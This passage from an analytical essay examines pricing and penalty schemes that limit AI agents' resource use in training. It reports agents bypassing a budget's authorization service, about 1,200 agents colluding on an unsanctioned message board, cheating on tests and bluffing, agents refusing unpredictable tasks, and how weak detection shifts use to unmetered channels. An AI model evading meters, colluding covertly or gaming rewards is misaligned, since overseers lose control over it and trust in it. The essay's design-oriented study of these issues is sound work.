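The soft-price version began at about 126 interventions and settled near 82, never approaching 40. The extra interventions improved control. Five training runs with the hard limit kept the patient in range 89.5% to 91.7% of the time, well short of the soft-price version's 96.7%. The difference in total reward is too small to interpret, since those five runs ranged from −28.1 to −31.1. The researchers tried only one price, in one training run, so the result shows that a price can be far too low, but not that every price would fail.

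Blocking an action may not teach an agent to stop attempting it. The researchers also trained a simpler controller, which set both kinds of insulin with a single policy. The software blocked over-budget interventions on 51% of that controller's steps, compared with 14% for MINT. Both kept to the budget, but the simpler controller would probably have exceeded it without the block. An agent trained with a cutoff may therefore need the same cutoff when it is deployed.

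Two other controllers, trained with a cost signal that was adjusted during training, erred in the opposite direction. They gave about a tenth as much insulin as MINT and kept the patient in range only 11–12% of the time. A controller that used a similar learning method without the signal managed only 12.6%, so the researchers do not blame the constraint, even though the results look like the effect of an excessive penalty.

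### Limits on agents already in use

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments. They applied limits to existing Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models without training them, so the results show how limits affect a run, not what an agent learns from them.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, against no token limit and 6 rounds | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved, against 60.0% |
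| Research on 50 topics by three agents in sequence | Token budgets and search limits, against none | Budgets handed out never exceeded the total; one agent overran and the software halted it |
| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23% fewer tokens; no significant difference in quality |
| 50 logic puzzles | Three contract modes, from "urgent" to "balanced" | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |

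In the programming experiment, agents with a contract used an average of 3,461 of the 50,000 tokens allowed, so the token limit itself can rarely have applied. The lower limit on rounds and the prompts about remaining budget probably account for most of the saving. Agents without a contract averaged 34,606 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 73,000, so a few runaway runs raised the average considerably. The contracts prevented such runs, but they may also have reduced the number of problems solved, which was 37 with a contract and 42 without. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), though 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size.

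Rare failures had a similar influence in the research experiment. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but only 1.4 times lower after leaving out one disastrous run without a contract. In the crisis experiment, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract finished the same task.

Loosening the limits raised the success rate on the puzzles from 70% to 86%. The urgent mode allowed 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, while the balanced mode allowed 90 seconds and a moderate amount. Ye and Tan attribute the gain to reasoning effort. But the share of puzzles that ran out of time fell by the same 16 percentage points, from 26% to 10%, so the longer time limit may explain much of the gain.

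Ye and Tan's software acts on token use after each call. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks the budget beforehand. In RSIGym, a research agent tries to improve another AI model by changing its training data, training settings or the software around it. The agent works in a container without a GPU and requests training, model access, evaluation and extra computing from five separate services.

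Each request carries a key issued for that run. Before doing any work, the service receiving the request checks with a shared authorization service whether the key permits it and whether any budget remains. It then does the work and reports the cost, which the authorization service records in an itemized ledger. The ledger does not rely on the agent's report of what it did. Once the budget is gone, the agent cannot start any paid operation, and the platform stops training already in progress. The agent can check its balance at any time.

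An agent can still overrun its budget if the platform checks the balance before a job and charges for it afterward. A job that starts with one dollar left may cost more than a dollar, and an agent that submits several jobs at once may get them all approved before it is charged for any of them, unless the platform sets the money aside in advance. The limit had little chance to affect the main experiments, in which six agents had 500 dollars for each of five benchmarks and spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of their totals. Meng and colleagues evaluated these research agents but did not train them, so the experiments don't show what an agent would learn from running out of money.

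In another run, a research agent accessed models through a channel that the budget did not meter. Its requests bypassed the authorization service, so the service could not refuse them or charge for them. A separate agent monitoring the research agent's actions in real time reported this. Meng and colleagues then stopped the run and excluded it from their results.

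## Whether the incentive to use unmeasured channels disappears

A default charge removes the incentive for undeclared use if an agent loses more from the charge, on average, than the use adds to its score. This depends on the size of the charge, how often the training system detects undeclared use, and how often it charges honest runs by mistake.

### When honest work scores higher

Let S be the average score of an honest run, and let g be the amount that undeclared use adds to it. The gain can come from a higher chance of success or from ordinary charges that the agent avoids. In the earlier choice between a GPU and a shared server, both routes succeeded, so the server's g of 0.2 consisted entirely of avoided charges. A run with undeclared use pays K with probability q, the detection rate, and an honest run pays K with probability f, the false-charge rate. The average rewards are

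honest run = S − fK

run with undeclared use = S + g − qK

The honest run has the higher average if K(q − f) is greater than g, which means

K > g/(q − f)

The charge sometimes falls on honest runs too. At the lowest K that deters undeclared use, each honest run loses fg/(q − f) on average. The table gives the results for g = 0.3.

| Detection rate, q | False-charge rate, f | K must exceed | Average loss per honest run |
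|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 5% | No K is high enough | – |
| 10% | 0.2% | 3.1 | 0.006 |

With a detection rate of 60%, a moderate charge is enough and honest runs lose little. At 10%, the charge has to be six times the value of a successful run, and honest runs lose as much on average as the hidden channel was worth. If the detection rate q is no higher than the false-positive rate f, undeclared use is charged no more often than honest work, and no charge deters it. With perfect detection and no false positives, the charge K only has to exceed g, the gain from the hidden channel, which gives the break-even price of 5/6 in the eight-run example.

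The last row has the same detection rate as the second, but honest runs lose about one fiftieth as much. The loss can also be written as g/(q/f − 1), so for a given g it depends only on how many times more often the system charges undeclared use than honest work. A low detection rate is therefore acceptable if the system charges honest runs much less often still. This favors investigating before charging, as nuclear inspectors do. If an inquiry cleared 90% of the flagged honest runs in the second row and wrongly cleared 10% of the flagged runs with undeclared use, f would fall to 0.5% and q to 9%. The required charge would drop to 3.5 and the honest loss to about 0.02, although the designer would no longer be charging by default.

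The economics of law enforcement uses a similar formula without the false-charge rate. If the police catch one offender in ten, a fine of ten times the harm makes the average fine per offense equal to the harm. Higher fines can then replace more policing at low cost, but only if innocent people never have to pay them.

A reward gate cannot impose a charge of 6, because it takes away at most the run's score. Suppose honest runs succeed 60% of the time, runs with undeclared use succeed 90% of the time, and the gate wrongly closes on 5% of honest runs. Honest runs then earn 0.57 on average, and runs with undeclared use earn 0.9 × (1 − q), where q is the fraction of them that the gate catches. Honest runs earn more only if q is above about 37%. If q is 10%, runs with undeclared use earn 0.81.

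A tolerance band can help even though it lowers the detection rate. For the earlier network meter and a 10 MB leak, q − f is about 48 percentage points with or without the 10 MB band, so the flat charge has to exceed about 0.63 either way. But the band reduces the average loss for honest runs from 0.31 to 0.01.

### What training does with imperfect detection

The condition compares averages, and a training algorithm may not follow them closely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a related problem, a checker that sometimes rewards wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. They model GRPO, a common algorithm of the kind that compares runs in groups. In their model, the direction of training depends only on

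J = share of good answers rewarded − share of bad answers rewarded

When J is positive, training eliminates bad answers. When J is negative, bad answers come to dominate, and when it is zero, training favors neither good nor bad answers. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately added errors and found that training changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on such errors, also treats J as scaling the learning signal.

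For undeclared use, a "good answer" is an honest run and the reward is avoiding the charge. Honest runs avoid it with probability 1 − f and runs with undeclared use with probability 1 − q, so J equals q − f. In this model, the only benefit of a bad answer is a mistaken reward, so nothing corresponds to g. A positive q − f is therefore necessary for deterrence but not sufficient, because K must also outweigh the gain.

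In the model, as long as some good answers go unrewarded, the share of bad answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/(J × number of updates). With f at 5%, a detection rate of 10% would need eleven times as many updates as a rate of 60% to reduce bad answers to the same low level. Even that may be optimistic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some wrong programs through but still separate right from wrong on average. In two of the three sets of runs, wrong programs' share of the reward stayed flat, and doubling the length of training did not change that, although the theory predicts that wrong programs should die out under such tests.

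Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can make the size of a charge irrelevant, and it can also invalidate the condition. Suppose seven honest runs score 0.7 each, an eighth scores 1 through undeclared use, and there are no false charges. After the division, the eighth run has an advantage of about +2.6. If the training system catches it, any charge above 0.3 changes its advantage to about −2.6. At a detection rate of 10%, the average advantage is about +2.1, so training reinforces undeclared use however high K is. Training would discourage it only if the detection rate exceeded 50%. The effect is less extreme when honest scores vary, but a designer who relies on a large charge for rare detections should leave this division out.

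The gain g can also change as the agent learns. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models that can either make an honest attempt at a problem or bluff. Honest attempts earn more reward than bluffs once their success rate passes a threshold. In four runs where the success rate started at 95% of the threshold and a checker rewarded only valid attempts, honesty first fell from 37–51% to 4–15%. The remaining attempts improved enough to pass the threshold, and honesty recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps. In control runs, where the reward ignored whether an attempt was valid, attempts did not improve in the same way, and below the threshold they dwindled within 40 to 80 steps. If honest attempts disappear before the threshold is passed, honesty does not recover.

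A default charge could produce the same race. Suppose undeclared use succeeds 90% of the time, and the success rate of honest work rises from 50% to 70% during training, so g falls from 0.4 to 0.2. With q at 60% and f at 5%, K must exceed 0.73 at the start but only 0.36 later. A charge of 0.5 would be too low at first but high enough later, provided the agent still makes honest attempts by then. This is another reason to start with a high charge and lower it.

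### Random errors and average detection rates

Wong and colleagues came closest to testing the condition directly, although they studied cheating on programming problems. They simulated a monitor by randomly flipping 10% of the runs' true labels, then penalized the runs it flagged. The monitor therefore caught 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones. The expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

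The figures follow from the paper's scoring. Code that compiles earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns 3, so a successful cheat earns 3.5. A penalty of 3 in nine runs out of ten reduces that to 0.8 on average. The model solved about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned 1.55 on average, or 1.25 after a penalty in one run out of ten. In the terms used above, g is 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95, and K must exceed 1.95/0.8, or about 2.4, which the penalty of 3 does. If the monitor were right only 70% of the time, K would have to exceed 4.9. With a penalty of 3, cheating would then earn 1.4 on average and an honest attempt 0.65.

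The simulated monitor's mistakes were random, which favours the designer. Realistic monitors in the same experiments did worse than their accuracy before training suggested. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers whose mistakes follow a pattern and found that different patterns could slow learning, stall it or make it collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which would happen. The researchers chose the patterns by hand and used a fairly simple task, so the result shows that patterned errors can have these effects, but not how often they do.

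Errors in resource metering are likely to follow a pattern, because a meter covers some channels and misses others. The test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* had a similar fault. Close to half of the reward they gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and this was concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance, even though the suites looked harmless on average.

Suppose two thirds of an agent's undeclared use goes through a network connection, where the system detects 88% of it. The other third goes through a shared server that no meter covers. Runs that use the server are still charged 5% of the time, which is the false-positive rate for honest runs. The overall detection rate is therefore about 60%. If that rate applied to both channels, a charge of 0.6 would be high enough to remove an advantage of g = 0.3. At the actual rates, undeclared use of the network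 incurs an average charge of 0.53, which outweighs the advantage. Use of the server incurs an average charge of 0.03, the same as an honest run, so it keeps the whole advantage.

Training would therefore reduce use of the network and increase use of the server. The overall detection rate would fall from 60% towards 5% even though nobody had changed a meter. The system would also charge fewer runs, which a designer could easily mistake for success. To check whether the condition holds, a designer needs a separate detection rate for each channel, but a channel that nobody has thought of has no measured rate.

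### When metered resources become more expensive

Charges also affect the channels they do not cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher teaches both basic skills and higher-order thinking, but a test can measure only the basic skills. If the two compete for the teacher's attention, a bonus for test results draws it away from higher-order thinking, so the best bonus is smaller than it would be if the teacher taught only basic skills.

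If measurement is exact or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for higher-order thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder it gets for the teacher to add effort on one task as effort on the other rises, and C₂₂ measures how quickly adding effort on higher-order thinking gets harder. With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0.8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.6 instead of 1. If the two tasks are perfect substitutes and nothing measures higher-order thinking, the best bonus is zero, and an employer who pays for one task gets none of the other.

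Charging for metered resources gives the agent an incentive to use any unmetered resource that does the same job. The charges it avoids are part of g, so raising the price of the metered route raises g for the hidden one. This is why doubling the GPU price in the earlier example doubled the shared server's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4. With q at 60% and f at 5%, the charge needed to deter use of the server would also double, from 0.36 to 0.73.

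Default-deny pricing adds to the incentive to use unmeasured channels when an agent has declared less than it needs. For example, an agent that has used all its declared searches and needs four more could get them from an unmetered search service instead of the metered one.

| Rule for searches beyond the declaration | Cost of four more searches | What the unmetered service saves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary price, 0.01 each | 0.04 | 0.04 |
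| Amendment at 0.02 each | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Default charge, 0.05 each | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reward gate, for a run that would score 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents have the most reason to use a channel the system cannot detect when the rule for visible overruns is strictest. They would often face this incentive because they forecast their resource needs poorly. Letting them amend their declarations weakens the incentive by giving them a legitimate way to continue with a smaller penalty.

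The effect reverses if the hidden channel requires a metered resource. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative when effort on one task makes the other easier, and the best bonus then rises. In the server example, suppose using the server took 25 metered tool calls instead of 10. At 0.02 per call, the server route would score 0.5, below the GPU route's 0.6, even though server time was still free. A designer who wants to discourage unknown channels should therefore look for resources many of them would need, such as network connections, and be more cautious about raising prices on resources those channels could replace.

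Holmstrom and Milgrom's results come from a theoretical model of people who weigh their options. Training involves no such foresight, and it reinforces a substitute only if some rollouts happen to use it. Lamb and colleagues saw a small example of substitution in the extra tool calls an agent made under a limit on turns, though those calls were permitted and visible. Nobody appears to have measured how far a higher charge on metered resources moves an agent towards hidden ones.

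### Inside the residual, outside every meter, or closed

What a higher charge can do depends on where the channel lies in relation to the meters.

| Channel | Detection rate | Effect of raising K |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the residual | Above f, and higher for larger use | Deters once K exceeds g/(q − f) |
| Outside every meter | Equal to f, or below it | No effect, or a stronger incentive to use it |
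| Physically closed | Irrelevant while it stays closed | None needed |

The default charge can deter use of an unnamed channel that a coarse meter covers, but only if the use is large compared with the meter's error. For the network meter with its 10 MB band, deterring a 10 MB leak requires a K of about 0.63. If 2 MB were enough to gain the same 0.3, the detection rate would be only about 3 percentage points above the false-charge rate, so K would have to exceed 9.4 and honest runs would lose 0.21 on average.

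An agent that uses a channel no meter covers is charged only by mistake, as honest agents are. If both are charged equally often, the charge K cancels out of the comparison and the whole of g remains. But the agent may be charged less often than an honest one, because moving work off a metered resource leaves less use for the meter to misread. A higher charge then strengthens the incentive to use the hidden channel. For example, if g is 0.3, honest runs are charged 5% of the time and runs through the hidden channel are charged 2% of the time, the channel's total advantage is 0.3 + 0.03K, which is 0.33 when K is 1 and 0.48 when K is 6.

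If a channel is physically closed, for instance because the agent's machine has no connection to the shared server, no rollout can gain from it, so training has nothing to reinforce, whatever the charge. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a parallel from office rules, where a ban on personal phone calls is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. In their model, an employer should restrict outside activities most where performance is hardest to measure, and should ban the activity that would absorb too much of the employee's time, which is not necessarily the least valuable one. Likewise, a designer may have good reason to disconnect a useful server if nobody can meter it, and less reason if a reliable meter is available.

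Designers can close only the channels they know about, and they may not know them all. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The board ran on a service the agents were allowed to use for installing software, and there were also smaller boards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the boards let agents pool their work and computing power across separate runs.

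Such pooling is hard to charge for even if the system meters every token. Suppose two agents each declare 100,000 tokens and use exactly that many, but one of them uses 40,000 of its tokens on the other's problem. The logs account for all 200,000 tokens, so the residual is zero, yet one agent has benefited from 140,000. Access to the software service would not have stood out either, since any honest agent might have declared it.

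The incident is weaker evidence about incentives. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. But it believes the behaviour first generalized from training in which agents were allowed to work together, and no published comparison shows whether a charge would have changed it. The July activity did not improve the agents' evaluation scores. An agent may therefore keep using a channel in a setting where it gains nothing from it, so removing g does not guarantee that the behaviour stops.

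### Uses that nobody anticipated

A defender of default-deny pricing can reply that the default charge exists because lists are incomplete. With it in place, the designer does not have to predict how the next agent will obtain computing power or move data.

The reply is largely right within the residual. If an agent finds a new way to send data out, the transfer still adds to the network total, and the system can charge for it without knowing its purpose or destination. The system can also charge for a metered tool that the agent did not declare. An ordinary cost term would charge for neither. But the defender cannot promise that the charge will be high enough, since nobody knows g for a use that nobody anticipated. A designer can only choose K for some assumed maximum g. With q at 60% and f at 5%, a K of 1 deters any use that adds less than 0.55 to the score.

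Default-deny pricing cannot charge for resource use that no meter registers, so the incentive to use unmeasured channels remains. A default-allow cost term also leaves these channels free, but default-deny pricing charges more for metered overruns, which gives the agent a stronger reason to use them. A designer who replaces a mild cost term with a strict default charge could therefore reduce undeclared use in metered channels but increase it in unmetered ones.

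The charge adds nothing while a closed channel stays closed. It is most useful as a backup if the closure fails and something detects what gets through, as the firewall did in the ROME incident. OpenAI's software service also gave a coarse signal when heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July. Comparing the service's total load with the load that software installation should produce might have left a residual that included some of the message traffic. This comparison would have been less likely to reveal a few short messages, which could be as useful to an agent as a large transfer.

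Closing a channel can fail, and raising the charge K does nothing where the detection rate q equals the false-charge rate f, so a designer has more to gain from extending the meters. In the shared-server example with g = 0.3, no charge deters use of the server while q and f are both 5%. If a meter on the server's total load raised q to 60% without raising f, any charge above 0.55 would be enough.

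## How much useful capability is lost

A charge can make an agent use fewer resources without making it less capable. Ye, Yao and colleagues judged 68% of their agents' tool calls removable, and a charge that stops such calls reduces waste. An agent loses capability only if it solves fewer tasks than it could have with the same resources. Under default-deny pricing, an agent may abandon a resource it knows how to use because the charge exceeds the benefit. It may never try a resource often enough to learn how useful it is. It may also refuse tasks whose needs are hard to forecast, since an agent that declares nothing and stops at once is charged nothing.

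### When a useful resource stops paying

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, derive a condition under which training drives out a tool. Their agent answers questions about live video. It sees the last four frames, and it can answer at once, zoom in, recall earlier footage or wait for new frames. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −η, and each tool has a weighted cost, λC. If the agent is right with probability p₀ without a tool and p with it, the average rewards are

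answering directly = p₀ − η(1 − p₀)

using the tool = p − η(1 − p) − λC

The tool earns less than a direct answer if

p − p₀ < λC/(1 + η)

If using a tool deducts 0.2 from the reward and errors carry no penalty, training discourages the use of any tool that raises accuracy by less than 20 percentage points. Scoring a wrong answer at −1 lowers the threshold to 10 points, because avoiding an error is then worth twice as much.

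By the same arithmetic, the four searches the agent needed beyond its declaration must raise its chance of success by 4 percentage points to justify the ordinary price, 8 points to justify an amendment, and 20 points to justify the default charge. Under a reward gate, no gain is large enough to justify them. If the ordinary price reflects what a search costs, an agent that drops searches worth less than 4 points is avoiding waste. The default charge reduces useful capability when it deters searches worth between 4 and 20 points.

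The amount of useful capability lost depends on whether the agent can tell when it needs the resource. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and an archive raises the chance of success by 50 points on one task in ten and does nothing for the rest. An agent that consults the archive on every task gains 5 points on average, so a charge above 0.05 per task exceeds the benefit. An agent that recognizes the right tasks gains 50 points on each of them and would keep using the archive at a charge of 0.20, but it can learn to recognize those tasks only by using the archive.

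Li and colleagues' charge was small. With λ at 0.03, η at 0.5 and C never above 1, the threshold is at most 2 points. When they kept the charge but removed a bonus for useful evidence, the smaller of their two models never zoomed in after training. In a separate test of the fully trained version, allowing it only the zoom tool raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 56.8%, so the tool's benefit appears to have been well above the threshold. The model more likely failed to learn to zoom because it rarely tried than because of the charge. Before any training, it had zoomed in on only one of 1,640 test questions, although supervised training on example tool calls may have raised that rate before reinforcement learning began. The larger model started at 26% and still zoomed in on 15% of questions after training without the bonus. The charge applied both with and without the bonus, so the comparison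 does not isolate the charge's effect.

### Tools that disappear without a charge

The timing of a charge may matter as well as its size. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that strong penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether, when it should be learning which tasks need them. They criticize OTC, a 2025 method whose reward combines correct answers with economy in tool calls, for this reason. The criticism is plausible, because a search engine might add 30 points once an agent can use it well but only 5 while the agent still writes poor queries. A charge of 0.10 would then make the agent stop searching before it improved. But Chen and colleagues did not include OTC in their experiments, so they have not tested whether the warning applies to it.

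A drop in tool use does not by itself show that a charge caused it, because tool use can also drop without one. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting a closer look at parts it chose. After supervised training on examples, the model made 2.5 requests per run. It then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and correct formatting and did not charge for requests. Within seven steps, it was making only 0.02 requests per run.

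One reason was that the model already had enough frames to answer many questions, so a request seldom improved its score. Its formatting also broke down, and the software could not carry out malformed requests. An older model with weaker tool habits kept its formatting but made no requests during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues attribute the *ParaVT* collapse to tool costs, but the reward included no such costs.

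Counts taken during training can also understate how often a model makes requests in tests. The final *ParaVT* model, trained with an improved method, averaged only 0.21 requests per run during training, when it sampled its outputs at random. In tests, where it always chose its most likely output, it made at least one request on over 99% of questions.

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model that could zoom in on a photograph before answering a question about where objects were. They too did not penalize tool use, and they left overlong runs out of the update to avoid penalizing it indirectly. They also trained versions with the tool banned, with a bonus for using it, and with a term that encourages varied output.

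| Training | Runs using the tool, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | None | 58.1% |
| Bonus for tool use | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Varied output encouraged | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Varied output encouraged, tool banned | None | 57.8% |

The model scored 54.5% before this training, so it improved while giving up the tool. Forcing tool use up to 100% added less than a point. But agents that had the tool early on did better than those that never had it, though both groups ended up answering almost entirely without it. The difference is 1.1 points with ordinary training, which could be chance variation between runs, and 5.1 points when training encouraged variety. Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding because it helps the agent learn and then becomes unnecessary.

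If that is right, a default charge that discourages early use of a resource could reduce the final agent's ability without this showing in its later resource use. A charge is milder than a ban, however, and the agent can still legitimately explore an unfamiliar tool by declaring it at the ordinary price. But at the earlier prices, an agent does best not to declare a tool it has less than a 20% chance of needing, and an unfamiliar tool will usually fall below that threshold. If the agent tries the tool in one run out of a hundred, only about 8% of groups of eight runs contain a trial, and the default charge counts against each trial.

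### Tasks whose needs are hard to forecast

An agent can avoid the penalty for a bad forecast by not attempting the task. Suppose two tasks each take 20 searches on average, and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at either one, however many searches it makes. In most runs, the number of searches is within a factor of 1.34 of the median on the predictable task and within a factor of 3 on the unpredictable one. The prices are again 0.01 and 0.05, and the agent declares the best number of searches for each task.

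| | Predictable task | Unpredictable task |
|---|---|---|
| Average charge at the ordinary price for actual use | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average reward for trying, at that price | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average charge under default-deny pricing | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Average reward for trying, under default-deny pricing | 0.21 | −0.10 |

Under default-deny pricing, the agent does better by refusing the unpredictable task, even though it uses no more resources on that task than on the other and succeeds as often. If the agent can amend its declaration in time at 0.02 per search, the average charge on the unpredictable task falls to about 0.35, and the task is worth attempting again.

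Penalizing wrong answers protects useful tools but can make the agent refuse more often. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and stopping scores 0, an agent that is right half the time averages 0 before any charge. Any charge brings that average below 0, so the agent scores best by refusing both tasks. To prevent this, the designer has to score giving up as a wrong answer.

No published experiment appears to have varied predictability in this way while holding average use fixed. The closest evidence of refusal under a broad penalty comes from *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced a grid-world game based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow, die or persist according to their neighbours. The agent earns points by building or removing patterns and can easily wreck fragile ones nearby. Training penalised the agent for every cell that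 differed from its starting state, except the cells it was supposed to change.

The table gives the share of the task completed and then the damage to fragile patterns, where 0 means none. Each figure is an average over 100 levels played ten times.

| Task | No penalty | 0.5 per cell | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, still board | 48%, 0.35 | 48%, 0.33 | 42%, 0.21 | 26%, 0.13 | 27%, 0.13 |
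| Remove, still board | 76%, 0.27 | 70%, 0.21 | 70%, 0.19 | 49%, 0.12 | 53%, 0.10 |
| Build, random growth nearby | 48%, 0.27 | 39%, 0.22 | 29%, 0.23 | 3%, 0.07 | not tested |
| Remove, random growth nearby | 76%, 0.28 | 70%, 0.23 | 29%, 0.10 | 1%, 0.01 | not tested |

On still boards, a penalty of 1.0 reduced damage by 30–40% and lowered completion by 6 points. On boards with random growth, a penalty of 1.5 nearly eliminated the damage, but only because the agent had almost stopped working. The results were worst on a fifth task, which only required the agent to reach an exit. Agents completed 64.0% of levels without a penalty, 6.7% with a penalty of 0.1 and 3.4% with a penalty of 0.2, while damage rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and then to 0.75.

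The penalty applied to every changed cell, including cells the agent had not changed, so an agent on a board with random growth lost points soon after a level began. Wainwright and Eckersley report that this discouraged it from starting new levels. A charge on the residual could likewise discourage an agent from starting work on a machine that other people are using heavily. In the removal task with random growth, a penalty of 0.5 also raised the disturbance to the randomly growing patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because agents destroyed new growth to return the board to its starting state.

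These agents were small neural networks without memory, which often got stuck at obstacles even when there was no penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley chose a crude penalty as a baseline and did not expect it to work well on changing boards. The results show how abruptly useful work can disappear as a penalty rises, but they give little evidence of the penalty at which this would happen for a language model.

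### Remedies and what they give back

A designer can teach the agent to use a resource from examples before reinforcement learning begins. When Chen and colleagues skipped this stage, their 7-billion-parameter agent's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from several Wikipedia pages, fell from 54.1 to 32.7, but it still made about two tool calls per question. The examples seem to have taught it to use tools well, but they did not determine how often it used them. Examples also do not protect a habit once reinforcement learning starts, since the *ParaVT* model lost its habit within seven steps.

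The agent is not charged for resource use while it is copying examples. If some of the examples use an unmetered server, the agent starts reinforcement learning already knowing how to use it, and so makes the attempts that training can then reinforce. The designer therefore has to check the examples for undeclared use, with the same meters that may miss it later.

Starting with a low charge and raising it gradually gives the agent time to become skilled before it has to limit its resource use. The evidence for this is thin. Wainwright and Eckersley raised their penalties slowly to full strength, and the agents still stopped working at the higher settings. They did not compare this with a constant penalty, which might have done even worse.

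Chen and colleagues get a similar effect by tying the charge to how well the agent is doing. For each question they collect 16 runs, at least two of them without tools, and multiply a run's reward by

d + (1 − d) × exp(−β × extra calls)

where d is the share of the 16 runs that failed, extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any successful run, and β sets the strength of the charge. With β at 1, one extra call removes 16% of the reward if a quarter of the runs succeeded, and 47% if three quarters did. An agent that mostly fails is therefore nearly free to experiment. For about the first 25 steps, performance was similar at every β they tried, and later on very large values reduced accuracy.

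This charge seems to have cut wasted calls without reducing capability. The agent made 3.49 calls per HotpotQA question and scored 51.2 without the charge, compared with 1.99 calls and a score of 54.1 with it. Because the charge covered only logged calls to tools that the designers had provided, the result supports a carefully set charge on known resources more than a default charge on unknown ones.

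Both versions of this remedy weaken deterrence when undeclared use is most tempting. Suppose the charge, K, rises evenly from 0 to 1.1 over 100 updates. At a detection rate of 60%, K has to exceed 0.55 to deter use of the earlier hidden channel, so undeclared use has the higher average reward for the first 50 updates. Tying the charge to difficulty also weakens deterrence on hard tasks. In the earlier group with one honest success, two undeclared successes and five failures, Chen and colleagues' formula could remove at most three eighths of an undeclared success's reward, but deterrence required removing five sixths. A designer could apply the gentler schedule to overruns of declared resources and the full charge to undeclared ones from the start, but an agent would then be slow to discover useful tools it had not declared.

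If an agent tries a tool too rarely, a designer can reward it for getting useful evidence from the tool. Li and colleagues base a bonus on how much more likely a model is to give the correct answer after seeing the evidence the tool returned. With the bonus, their smaller model zoomed in on 12% of questions and its accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 57.8% without the bonus. *ParaVT* instead varies the number of frames the model starts with, so that the model sometimes needs to look more closely.

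A bonus for evidence rewards it regardless of source. Li and colleagues' bonus can reach 0.65 per run. If an agent could also earn it with material from an undeclared source, the gain from the hidden channel could rise from 0.3 to 0.95, and the charge needed to deter it would rise from 0.55 to about 1.7. The bonus should therefore apply only to evidence from declared resources. Encouraging varied output, as Kim and colleagues did, is harder to restrict this way because it makes the agent more likely to try everything, including unmetered channels.

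*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested charging only for unnecessary calls on an agent that had learned to search the web in response to irrelevant cues. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which do not. In some training runs, they attached an irrelevant tag to every factual question, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. The agent came to associate the tag with searching, and when the researchers put the label on grade-school mathematics problems, its search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%.

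Another language model then judged every tool call based on the question, the type of tool and the agent's input. The agent lost 0.5 for each call that a competent model would not have needed. Its search rate on the tagged problems fell to 0.2%, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. On harder mathematics, searches fell from 22.6% to zero, while accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.2%.

The charge clearly removed pointless searches, but whether it also removed useful ones is unknown. *Spurious Tool Use* gives the charged agents' results only for mathematics, where an agent that never searched would have scored just as well. Each condition also had only one training run, of 30 steps. The judge was strict enough to count double-checking as unnecessary, so an agent trained this way might skip checks that would have caught an error.

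Necessity is a poor test for undeclared use. An agent that cannot solve a task without a hidden server does need the server, so a judge applying this test would waive the charge where the agent has the most incentive to use it. The judge also sees only logged calls, so it cannot assess an unmeasured channel. The test could still be useful for overruns of declared resources, where it would spare an agent that needed 14 searches instead of 10. For undeclared resources, the designer would have to ask whether the agent was allowed to use them rather than whether they were useful.

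### Measuring the loss fairly

A designer can measure how much capability an agent loses under a default charge by plotting the share of tasks solved against total resources used, and including a control agent limited to the same total without the default charge. The figures below are invented to show why the control matters.

| Agent | Resources per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
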